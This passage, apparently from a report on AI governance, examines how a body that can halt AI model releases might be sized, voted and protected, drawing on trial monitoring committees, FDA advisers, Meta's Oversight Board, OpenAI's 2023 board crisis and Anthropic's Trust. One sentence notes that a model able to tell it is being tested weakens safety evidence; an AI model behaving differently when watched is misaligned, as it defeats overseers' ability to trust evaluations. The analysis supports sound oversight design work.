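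Boards in published trial plans stay close to that minimum. Three people oversee the antibiotic trial in *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, and five oversee the painkiller trial in *The Opioid Analgesic Reduction Study (OARS)*. The dialysis trial in *Comparative effectiveness of an individualized model of hemodialysis vs conventional hemodialysis* has six board members, including a patient and a caregiver. The vaccine trial in *Bringing optimised COVID-19 vaccine schedules to immunocompromised populations (BOOST-IC)* allows three to six. These trials are examples, not a survey, so they show normal board sizes but not the average.

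The FDA's 2024 draft guidance doesn't specify how many members a committee should have, but it recommends that the committee's charter define a quorum that includes "representation of scientific and other disciplines". A body that can halt a model release could do the same. Otherwise, a five-member body with a quorum of three could vote without anyone present who understands biological weapons.

DAMOCLES, a British research group, published the best-known model charter in *The Lancet* in 2005. The charter allows a committee to meet at short notice without some of its members, as long as a clinician and a statistician attend. If those present want to recommend something drastic, the chair should first check that the absent members agree. The committee should try to be unanimous, and it may be best for the chair to give an opinion last. Members can vote if they cannot agree, but the committee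 should not routinely tell the organizers how the vote went. Trials such as the one in *PROCalcitonin-based algorithm for antibiotic use in Acute Pancreatitis (PROCAP)* have adopted similar charters.

Committees that monitor clinical trials hide their votes to keep the trial blind. If a company hears that its committee split two to one over stopping, it can guess that the figures look unusual. An AI developer already knows its own test results, so this reason for hiding votes does not apply to a body that can halt a model release.

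The FDA's guidance draws on decades of experience, but it does not link a committee's size to the quality of its advice, so readers cannot learn from it whether six members spot a dangerous drug more reliably than three.

### Stopping rules fixed in advance

Unlike a company board, a trial committee also agrees, before it sees any results, how strong the evidence must be to stop the trial. It needs this rule because checking the results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely.

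Suppose a committee is monitoring a trial of a drug that does nothing, and it will declare a difference between the two groups if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If it looks at the data once, it has a 5% chance of being wrong. If it looks five times, at equal intervals, and stops at the first apparent difference, that chance rises to about 14%. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The table shows two standard corrections, each of which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%.

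| Look | Chance of a false alarm so far, with no correction | Pocock rule: stop if chance would produce the result less often than | O'Brien–Fleming rule: stop if less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule makes it very hard to stop a trial early, when a few patients can change the result, and barely raises the standard of evidence at the final analysis. Both rules set a threshold for the evidence, not for the number of votes. Once a committee agrees on a boundary, its members have much less to disagree about, and it matters less whether it has three members or six.

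A trial's stopping boundaries can differ for harm and benefit, and the FDA notes that stopping for harm should usually require less proof. Like a low threshold for halting a model release, this leads to more false alarms.

Even with a boundary, members have to use judgment. In 2002 the committee monitoring the Women's Health Initiative, a large US study of hormone therapy after menopause, recommended stopping the trial of estrogen combined with progestin after about five of the planned eight and a half years. Breast cancers, which the organizers had specifically planned to watch for, had crossed the boundary, and the overall harms exceeded the benefits.

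In a parallel trial of estrogen alone, women taking the hormone had more strokes and no fewer heart attacks. Committee members disagreed over whether to end the treatment or to continue it and write to the participants about the risk. The National Institutes of Health, the government agency that ran the study, decided to stop the treatment in early 2004, about a year ahead of schedule.

A split matters more in a halting body with the final word than in a committee that only recommends, because nobody else can settle the question and the outcome is whatever the body's rules set as the default.

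### The FDA's advisory committees

The FDA also consults committees about whether to approve a product once its trials are over. These are much larger than trial committees. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) describes 31 of them, which typically have nine permanent members. The FDA adds temporary voting members for particular meetings. In the paper's data, members cast 10,390 yes-or-no votes on 803 questions, or about 13 per question.

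The votes of FDA advisory committees do not bind the agency. Canen and Iaryczower cite government figures showing that the FDA fully follows 84% of the committees' recommendations and partly follows another 10%. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, which uses a narrower count, reports that 22% of the agency's final actions from 2008 to 2015 went against the committee. In three quarters of those cases, the FDA was more restrictive than its advisers.

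That last figure makes the FDA look more cautious than it was. The agency was more restrictive than its advisers recommended after 23% of favorable recommendations and less restrictive after 19% of unfavorable ones, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019). The rates are close, so most reversals were restrictive mainly because most recommendations were favorable.

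The FDA was more likely to depart from a committee whose members disagreed. For example, it approved selinexor, a drug for multiple myeloma, in July 2019 after a cancer committee voted 8 to 5 to delay approval. But it has also gone against a nearly unanimous committee. In 2020, ten members of another committee voted against the main evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, one was uncertain, and nobody voted in favor. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* lists aducanumab among the drugs that the agency approved after negative votes.

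An advisory vote can carry more information than a binding one. The FDA can treat an advisory committee's 13 to 0 vote differently from a 7 to 6 vote, whereas a body with a fixed halt threshold treats every vote above the threshold alike. But whoever receives the advice can find a reason to ignore it. The FDA has no revenue at stake when it decides on a drug, while an AI company's chief executive does when deciding whether to release a model.

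### What changed when members voted at the same time

Until the summer of 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud, one after another, and explained their votes as they went. The agency worried that later voters were following earlier ones, so since August of that year members have voted simultaneously by pressing buttons and explained their votes afterwards. But the FDA kept the votes public because it thinks each expert's opinion should be identifiable.

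*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compared 563 meetings from before and after the change. The share of questions that ended in a unanimous vote fell from about 45% to 26%, or to about 32% after adjusting for the product, the type of question and the makeup of the committee.

The researchers think unanimity fell more because discussion changed than because members stopped copying one another. A member who will hear the others vote first can learn their views without asking. If everyone votes at once, members have to ask beforehand. Using transcripts, the researchers measured the range of meaning in the words spoken at each meeting and found that discussions covered more ground after 2007. Talking time was also more equal, and the share of questions that members addressed to one another by name rose from 8% to about 10%. The broader discussion accounted for roughly half of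 the fall in unanimity.

They also checked what happened to the drugs.

| Drugs that the committee recommended and the FDA approved | One-by-one voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Later withdrawn or discontinued over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Later given a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |

The committees did not achieve this by rejecting more drugs. They recommended 67% before the change and 72% after it.

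This evidence is rare because it connects a voting rule to later outcomes, but it is fragile. If the true withdrawal rate had never changed, at least six of the eleven withdrawals would still fall in the earlier group by chance about one time in ten. The difference in boxed warnings is too large to dismiss as chance, but drugs from the earlier period have had more years to show problems. Every committee switched at the same time, so no comparison group still voted the old way, and Congress gave the FDA new drug safety powers that same autumn.

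Simultaneous voting doesn't remove every effect of speaking order. RAPS (2013) describes a study by Broniatowski and Magee of non-unanimous votes on one medical device panel. Members assigned to speak later were more likely to be in the minority, whether voting was sequential or simultaneous. If members simply copied earlier speakers, later speakers would be in the minority less often, so something else about speaking order must matter.

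Even on this evidence, it is worth having members of a halting body write down their votes before anyone reads one out, because this is easy for a board of five.

### Ending the debate and deciding the question

A committee's rule for ending discussion can differ from its rule for deciding the question. Canen and Iaryczower adapted Chan and colleagues' model of committee deliberation to study this. They trained software on the reasons members gave for their votes, then used it to score how far each passage of the presenters' speech favored approval. They then estimated how many members had to agree before a committee ended discussion.

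In 14 of the 15 committee groups, a single member with doubts could keep the discussion going, even though a simple majority could decide the question. In simulations, letting two thirds or a simple majority end the discussion made little difference, though it usually lowered the chance of a correct recommendation slightly. Removing the discussion altogether lowered that chance far more, by over ten percentage points in eight of the groups.

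A halting body could use the same combination. Any member could insist on another day of questions, within a limit, but could not halt the release alone. This would protect a lone specialist who has noticed something, though it would cause a short delay.

The accuracy estimates also suggest that a committee's membership matters. The chance of a correct recommendation was above 80% in seven of the groups and below 50% in four. Those four did poorly because their members leaned so far toward approval or rejection that they got nearly all of one kind of case right and many of the other kind wrong, not because they were badly informed. The cardiovascular committee, for example, was very good at rejecting bad products and poor at approving good ones.

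"Correct" here means correct according to the model, which infers the truth about a product from what presenters said about it, not from patient outcomes. Neither the authors nor the researchers who studied simultaneous voting tested whether larger committees did better, so the work on FDA committees supports particular rules for discussion and voting but no particular size.

### Meta's Oversight Board

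Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. Unlike the medical committees, the Board makes binding rulings, so Meta must restore or remove the post in question unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to but can reject.

The Board was meant to have about 40 members under its charter, but it has had roughly 20 since it began taking cases in 2020. Panels of five prepare the decisions, voting by majority if they cannot reach consensus. A majority of the full Board must then approve each decision. Published rulings describe minority views without naming who held them.

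The second vote matters because a panel's majority can differ from the full Board's. Suppose that a board of 21 would split 12 to 9 over a post if everyone considered it. A panel of five drawn at random would have a majority for the minority side 35% of the time. With a 15 to 6 split, this would happen 11% of the time. The full Board's vote catches these cases as long as members who were not on the panel read the draft carefully, but they may free-ride by leaving that to others.

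This arrangement lets a large body handle more cases than it could if all its members studied each one. An AI developer has far fewer releases than Meta has disputed posts, so a halting body gains little from panels unless it splits the work by subject. A body that used panels would also have to decide whether a panel's vote to halt takes effect at once or only when the full body agrees.

The Board's most famous case shows that a body with binding power can still leave the difficult decision to the company. In May 2021 the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, imposed after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that it had no end date. It gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty, and the company chose a two-year suspension.

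The Board is also limited by its speed. It allows itself about 90 days for an ordinary case, though it can rule on urgent ones within days. Meta's original decision usually stands until the Board rules, so delay favors that decision.

The Board's design is an example of practice, but there is no evidence that it leads to good decisions. Nobody has shown that its panels of five rule better than panels of three would. Testing this would require an agreed standard for which posts should have stayed up, and people disagree about that even when they have all the facts.

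### What an AI release lacks

Trial committees count events that everyone recognizes as harm, such as deaths and strokes, in two groups that differ only in their treatment. A body judging an AI model has no comparison group and no agreed measure of harm. Its members may have to weigh a slight increase in deceptive answers against a better filter for questions about pathogens, and reasonable people will disagree about which matters more.

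The harms that matter most have also not happened, which rules out a statistical boundary like those in the table of stopping rules. Clean test results provide little evidence about rare events. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent tests, a statistician can be 95% confident only that its rate of misbehavior is below about three in 1,000. Establishing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million clean tests. Even those would be weak evidence if the model could tell that it was being tested.

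A halting body can still commit in advance by writing down, before the company runs its tests, which results would make it halt the release unless the company fixes the problem. This list would be cruder than a trial's stopping boundary because members would have to choose the cutoffs by judgment. But they would choose them before they knew which model was at stake, how much it had cost or when the launch was due. They would also decide whether the company must show that a model is safe or the body must show that it is dangerous, a question on which METR's reviewers left room for disagreement.

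The difference in speed is the hardest to design around. The committee for the antibiotic trial planned to meet after 40, 100 and 200 patients, and its first two meetings were more than two years apart. AI developers can release new models within weeks of each other. A ruling that takes the Oversight Board's usual 90 days could arrive after the company had replaced the model.

The FDA doubts that a monitoring committee is worth having in trials that finish quickly, unless the organizers leave time for it to act. It suggests, among other things, pausing before raising the dose. An AI developer could likewise release a model to a limited group of users first and need the halting body's approval before widening access, though this works only while the company controls access.

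Some sponsors also have one committee follow a drug through all its trials, so that members can use what they learned from earlier ones. A standing body that followed a company's models in the same way could compare each model with its predecessor, which is probably the closest it would get to having a control group.

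## How oversight bodies lose their members or their power

A standing body that follows a company's models for years can use what it has learned only if it keeps its members and powers. Others can often take these away through an override, which is a power to reverse the body's decisions, replace its members or abolish it. Some company charters set out an override in detail, but the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 was not in any charter.

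### OpenAI in November 2023

At the time, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's for-profit business, and investors could not remove directors. Three of the six directors worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo of Quora; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the research organization RAND.

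On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and director. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman left the same day. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit business, learned of the dismissal only moments before the public did.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how the decision to dismiss Altman was reversed. Investors and senior managers pressed the board to bring him back. On Sunday the board refused and named Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Sutskever, who had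 voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Only D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

After Altman and Brockman left OpenAI's board, its only members were the four directors who had dismissed Altman. When Sutskever changed his mind, the other three still had a majority. They had the same legal powers as when they dismissed Altman, but almost nobody left to run the company.

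The employees also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, they had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

Whether Altman's dismissal was about safety affects what it can teach us about bodies that halt releases. After his return, OpenAI commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the review also found that the board had acted in a hurry, without warning important partners or letting Altman respond, and had not expected to destabilize the company. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the reviewers answered to directors who had taken over after the crisis, so outsiders cannot check how they weighed the evidence.

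Sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, broadly supports the finding about trust. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had written a long memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

Trust and safety are hard to separate on a board that depends on its chief executive for information. According to reporting that Fried and Reiter cite, OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. They could not have halted the release, whatever the board's halt threshold.

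### Whether a larger board would have fared better

OpenAI's board began 2023 with nine members, but Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year, and the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. A majority of nine is five, so the four directors who dismissed Altman would have needed one more vote on the full board. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. The three departures therefore probably helped make the dismissal possible.

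A larger board might also have included someone who had replaced a chief executive before and could have predicted how Microsoft and the staff would react. But a board of six could have included such a director too, so this is an argument for experience rather than size.

A larger OpenAI board would probably still have had to reverse its decision to fire Sam Altman. About 91% of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat believable. Nine directors would have faced the same threat, and they would have found it harder to keep the plan secret, which would have given Altman time to organize support before the vote.

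The evidence suggests that the board's size affected whether it dismissed Altman, but not whether it could withstand the reaction. This is one episode with no comparison case, so we cannot infer from it how often a larger board would do better.

A body that halts a release demands less of a company than those directors did. Employees who would resign over a chief executive's dismissal may well accept a delayed launch. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 without a revolt, but in that case its own researchers had raised the concerns. A long halt against management's wishes would be harder for employees to accept. Fried and Reiter point out that engineers can take an abandoned project to another company or start their own, so stopping a model at one developer may only move the work elsewhere.

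### Advisers whom a company can dismiss

Staff pressure also ended an advisory body at Google, much faster. On March 26, 2019, Google announced an eight-member outside council to advise it on AI ethics. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google closed the whole council on April 4, nine days after announcing it.

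Google's council had eight members, a reasonable size by almost any standard in the research on boards, and Google had deliberately picked people with different views. Neither its size nor its range of views kept it open, because Google could close it at any time. Google could have replaced one member or defended its choice, but closing the council was easier and did the company little harm.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, followed its ethics board's advice in 2019 not to put face recognition on its cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, leaving no more than three, and Axon paused the project.

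The resignations seem to have achieved what the vote had not. But members can resign only once, and afterwards Axon had no working board to examine its next product and could choose new advisers who were less likely to object. The threat to resign is therefore most useful before anyone carries it out, and it works only if losing its advisers would embarrass the company.

### Ben & Jerry's and the case against guardians

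These examples suggest that outsiders need more protection from the companies they oversee. Fried and Reiter, of Harvard Law School, argue that too much protection is also dangerous. They study "guardians", who choose their own successors, do not answer to investors, and can put a company's mission ahead of its profits. Critics usually complain that guardians give in to commercial pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, and hurt both the investors and the mission.

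The main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to keep an 11-seat board. Unilever appointed two members, and the other nine were independent directors who elected and could remove one another. The board was responsible for the social mission and for protecting the brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

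The arrangement lasted about 20 years without an open conflict. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because the independent directors wanted to end sales in the Israeli-occupied territories. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise the board had not wanted, that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. A year later Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names, both in Israel and in the territories where the directors had tried to end sales.

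Unilever moved its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, in 2025. Magnum then imposed a nine-year limit on service by Ben & Jerry's directors and counted years already served, which disqualified the chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees on the board. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

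This is strong evidence that votes alone do not give a body power. The independent directors held nine of 11 seats, but Unilever controlled the staff, the website and the money. The subsidiary's new owner eventually changed the bylaws as well. A halting body could be in the same position if the employees who release models answer only to the chief executive.

The evidence that the directors cost investors billions is weaker. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but the company had also just reported disappointing results. Fried and Reiter also list the chief executive's departure among the consequences, but it followed a failed attempt to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. Fried also discloses having been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

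Fried and Reiter's second example, OpenAI, fits less well. They argue that the directors dismissed Altman at least partly over safety and made OpenAI less safe, because he returned while safety-minded researchers such as Sutskever eventually left. They accept that the directors may have had other motives. If the review was right that safety was not the reason, the directors did not defeat their own purpose as the Ben & Jerry's board did. Fried and Reiter have found only three companies with guardians of this kind, and the third, Anthropic, has had no such crisis.

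The paper also argues, as Anthropic does in its risk rules, that restraint by one or two developers may do little good if their rivals carry on. This applies to any halting body inside a single company, however well protected its members are.

### Shareholders' power to end Anthropic's Trust

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design, in which a large enough majority of shareholders can change or end the Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. They call this power a kill switch. The Trust's legal advisers called it a "failsafe" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), and said that the required majority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and the need for commitment increased.

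On this account, the switch works mainly as a deterrent. Trustees and the directors they choose will avoid anything most shareholders would find outrageous. Fried and Reiter do not expect shareholders to use it against directors who were protecting humanity from a real danger, because shareholders would either not want to stop them or fear public criticism and government action if they did.

The contrary view is that a Trust that shareholders can abolish is weak in the most important decisions. A halt that costs billions of dollars is the kind of decision that would make shareholders consider abolishing the Trust, and trustees who know this may never support one. Fried and Reiter concede that this shareholder power makes trustees more likely to do too little.

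The disagreement depends on whether shareholders can recognize a justified halt. In most cases they probably can't, because an unreleased model has no record by which to judge the halt, and shareholders who are losing money will be inclined to see the halt as false. The deterrent would therefore discourage justified halts as well as false ones.

The strength of the deterrent depends on the size of the majority needed to override the Trust, which Anthropic had not disclosed when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026. According to loops, the company's charter in force in early October gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust without its consent, so the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

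The share sale changed who could use such a power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, though his summary gives no percentage. If the co-founders' 50.1% of the votes also counts when shareholders decide whether to end the Trust, the founders could block any attempt to end it. The table shows how much support they would need to end it themselves.

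| Majority needed to end the Trust | Votes needed besides the founders' 50.1% | Share of all other votes |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 16.6% | 33% |
| 75% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 85% | 34.9% | 70% |

If Mowshowitz is right, this weakens Fried and Reiter's defense of the switch as protection for investors against trustees who go too far. Two of the co-founders are Anthropic's chief executive and president, so the people best placed to end the Trust would include the executives whose decisions it is supposed to check. Outside investors would have less influence than before. Amazon and Google, whose large stakes once worried critics of the Trust, hold shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

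The founders' votes come from a single special share, which disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. The Trust's share has no end date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

OpenAI's investors have no equivalent of the switch. Holders of two thirds of the shares outside the OpenAI Foundation can remove up to a third of the for-profit company's directors in any 12 months, but the Foundation can immediately appoint replacements of its choice. The attorneys general who agreed to the 2025 restructuring also required OpenAI to keep its Safety and Security Committee and the committee's powers, a protection that Anthropic's Trust lacks. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including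 halting the release of models", even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. That is a firmer power than the ability to "request" delays that its chair, Zico Kolter, has described, though it does not specify how many members must agree.

This protection lasts only as long as the attorneys general insist on it. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the staff or the political strength to enforce it. Fortune (2026) quotes a warning that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

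The committee could also lose its independence while keeping all its formal power. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the for-profit company's board, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

### Empty seats and a trustee who joined the company

Vacancies can weaken an oversight body without anyone abolishing it. Anthropic's Trust has five seats but had only three trustees in January 2026, after Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined. Ben Bernanke became the fourth in the summer. In August, Kahn reports, Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The Trust then had three trustees until Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

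If the Trust decides by a majority of its serving members, two people could have chosen four of Anthropic's seven directors at those times. The Trust's rules are not public, so it may require more votes.

Having more seats gives some protection against losing a quorum. Suppose each seat is empty 20% of the time, independently of the others, which is no worse than the Trust's record in 2026. A body of five with a quorum of three could not vote about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% for a body of nine with a quorum of five. But seats do not usually fall empty independently. When appointments stop, as happened at the Federal Election Commission, a larger body still loses its quorum, but it takes longer.

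Cuéllar's move raises a different problem because a trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even though trustees hold no equity in the company. No public evidence suggests that this influenced Cuéllar during his roughly seven months as a trustee, and he may not have thought about the job until someone offered it. The remaining trustees can still see that agreeable colleagues may get attractive offers.

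A waiting period before former trustees could work for the company would remove most of this temptation, but it would also shrink an already small pool of candidates. A related weakness is that trustees consult Anthropic when choosing their successors, which gives the company influence over who joins. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls relying on five people in this way "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

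### Members whom a president can remove

The US Supreme Court has removed most of the protection that laws gave members of federal commissions against dismissal without good reason. This weakens one reason to think a public commission is safer than a company's committee.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The law let a president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Slaughter was told only that keeping her would be inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

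The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, that Slaughter's dismissal was lawful. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that the ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect members of independent commissions from dismissal without cause. The Court held that such protection violates the separation of powers when an agency's leaders exercise executive power.

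A federal commission that could halt AI releases would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could probably dismiss its members at any time. Voting rules would offer little protection. If a halt took four votes out of seven, and four commissioners voted to halt a model that the president wanted released, the president could dismiss one of them before the next vote, leaving only three votes for a halt. Reserving seats for the opposition party would not protect their holders either, since Slaughter and Bedoya held such seats when the president dismissed them.

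A president can also leave a commission without a quorum by dismissing members and not replacing them. Trump removed Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, from the Federal Election Commission in February 2025, so the commission lost its quorum when one more member left that April.

In a companion case, however, the Court did not let the president dismiss an official of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, according to the National Constitution Center. It is unclear whether a new AI commission could claim the same protection, and a company that had lost millions of dollars to a halt would have good reason to challenge it in court.

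*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the president's power over federal officials, so it does not apply to a state agency or a company committee that state attorneys general supervise. These bodies face other political risks. California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, and a successor could relax the conditions that now protect OpenAI's committee.

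## Comparing sizes and voting rules for a halting body

A company that protects a halting body from overrides still has to choose the body's size and voting rule. Few AI companies have had to do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 developers and found that only three had oversight by a board-level risk committee. In most cases the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to go ahead with a model.

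### Published advice

The most detailed advice covers AI ethics boards in general. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists the sizes of several boards that companies had set up.

| Board | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 | Binding rulings on posts |
| Microsoft's AETHER Committee | 20 | Advice to the company's leaders |
| Axon's first ethics board | 11 | Advice on police technology |
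| Axon's later advisory council | 11 in the US, 7 in the UK | Advice on a limited number of products |
| Google's advisory council | 8 | Advice on AI ethics |

These sizes are a poor guide for a halting body because they show what companies chose, not what worked. Google's board and Axon's first board collapsed, and only Meta's can make decisions that bind its company.

Schuett and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a board should have more members when it has more work, because a larger board can take more cases and study them in more detail. An AI developer has few releases to review, and staff can share the reading, so this rule favors a small body.

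Schuett and colleagues warn that a board may be unable to adopt some decisions if it sets its quorum or required majority too high, which would bias it toward inaction, and so toward release if release is the default. They also point out that a board cannot respond properly to an emergency if only the company can call a meeting.

One option they suggest is a contract that lets the company's directors override the oversight board if they reach the same voting majority as the board did. This would be risky for a halting body with a low threshold. If two of five members halted a release, the same 40% share would let three of seven directors reverse the halt, so an override would need a higher threshold.

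Tiell, Sandler and Basl (2019), in *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees*, recommend no particular size, because the right size depends on the organization and the range of its activities. They advise deciding in advance what the quorum is, what share of votes is required, whether ballots are secret, and whether any single member has a veto.

Newer proposals come closer to a halting body. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes a board of outside experts or government officials with the final say on whether a company's own staff may use a new model. That decision comes before any public release, so a body that votes only on public releases would have no vote on it.

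In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) suggest an independent body of five to seven members with fixed three-year terms. Only a majority of the other members could remove a member. But this body would judge companies' public statements about who can stop a model, while the power to stop one would belong to a supervisor inside the company who does not report to its chief executive.

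*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) concerns a single government-led project to build highly capable AI. It suggests modelling a board on two US nuclear safety bodies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which have up to five members each. The board would have to approve each new stage of a model's development by a supermajority, so a minority could block it. These sizes come from precedent and judgment, so it is worth checking how bodies of five and nine perform under different voting rules.

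### Three designs with working and lost seats

Suppose, as in the earlier voting arithmetic, that each member independently votes to halt 70% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. The three designs are a five-member board that needs three votes to halt a release, a five-member board that needs two, and a nine-member board that needs three.

Their results differ most when some members will never vote to halt, perhaps because the chief executive has won them over or the company chose people who always trust its tests. If the rules require a fixed number of votes, such a member has the same effect as an empty seat, so the table counts both as lost seats. If a body of five needs three votes to halt, for example, losing one seat means all three must come from the other four members.

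| Design | Models stopped | No seat lost | One lost | Two lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, three votes | Dangerous | 83.7% | 65.2% | 34.3% |
| Five members, three votes | Safe | 5.8% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Five members, two votes | Dangerous | 96.9% | 91.6% | 78.4% |
| Five members, two votes | Safe | 26.3% | 18.1% | 10.4% |
| Nine members, three votes | Dangerous | 99.6% | 98.9% | 97.1% |
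| Nine members, three votes | Safe | 26.2% | 20.3% | 14.8% |

Majority voting on a body of five is the most fragile design. With two seats lost, it allows the release of about two thirds of dangerous models. Even with two seats lost, a body of nine with a three-vote threshold stops slightly more dangerous models and far fewer safe ones than a full body of five with a two-vote threshold.

To make halts impossible, a company would have to win over three members of the five-member body if a halt takes three votes, or four if it takes two. On the nine-member body, where a halt takes three votes, it would have to win over seven.

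If 2% of models are dangerous and a false release is 100 times as harmful as a false halt, a five-member body's errors per 1,000 releases do as much harm as 383 false halts when halting takes three votes, and 319 when it takes two. For a nine-member body, the figure is 265 with three votes. Requiring four votes would lower it to 135, but it would be 285 if the body lost two seats and still needed four votes.

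The advantage of nine members again shrinks when members share the same reading of the evidence. If this happens in 30% of cases, the loss is 424 units for nine members with a three-vote rule and 462 for five members with a two-vote rule, so the larger body's advantage falls from 17% to 8%.

When the threshold is a share of the serving members, seats held by people who never vote to halt can do more harm than empty seats. Suppose a halt needs a majority of the serving members of a five-seat body. With two seats empty, two of the remaining three members can halt a release, and they stop 78.4% of dangerous models. With two seats held by people who never vote to halt, all three of the other members must agree, and they stop only 34.3%. A company that wanted to weaken this body would do better to fill the seats with loyal people than to leave them empty.

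Low thresholds have the opposite weakness, because a member who always votes to halt in effect lowers the threshold by one. One such member would raise the share of safe models stopped from 26.3% to 59% on a five-member body that needs two votes to halt, and from 26.2% to 49.7% on a nine-member body that needs three. On a five-member body that needs three votes, the share would rise only to 18.1%.

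Requiring a supermajority to approve a release has the same effect as a low halt threshold when every seat is filled. If a release needs four votes from a body of five, two objectors can stop it. But if one seat is empty, all four remaining members must approve, and the body stops 59% of safe models. If two are empty, it cannot approve anything. The rule in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* therefore protects the public against vacancies, but it gives the company a strong reason to fill them quickly and perhaps to seek a say in who fills them.

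### Rules that let a minority act

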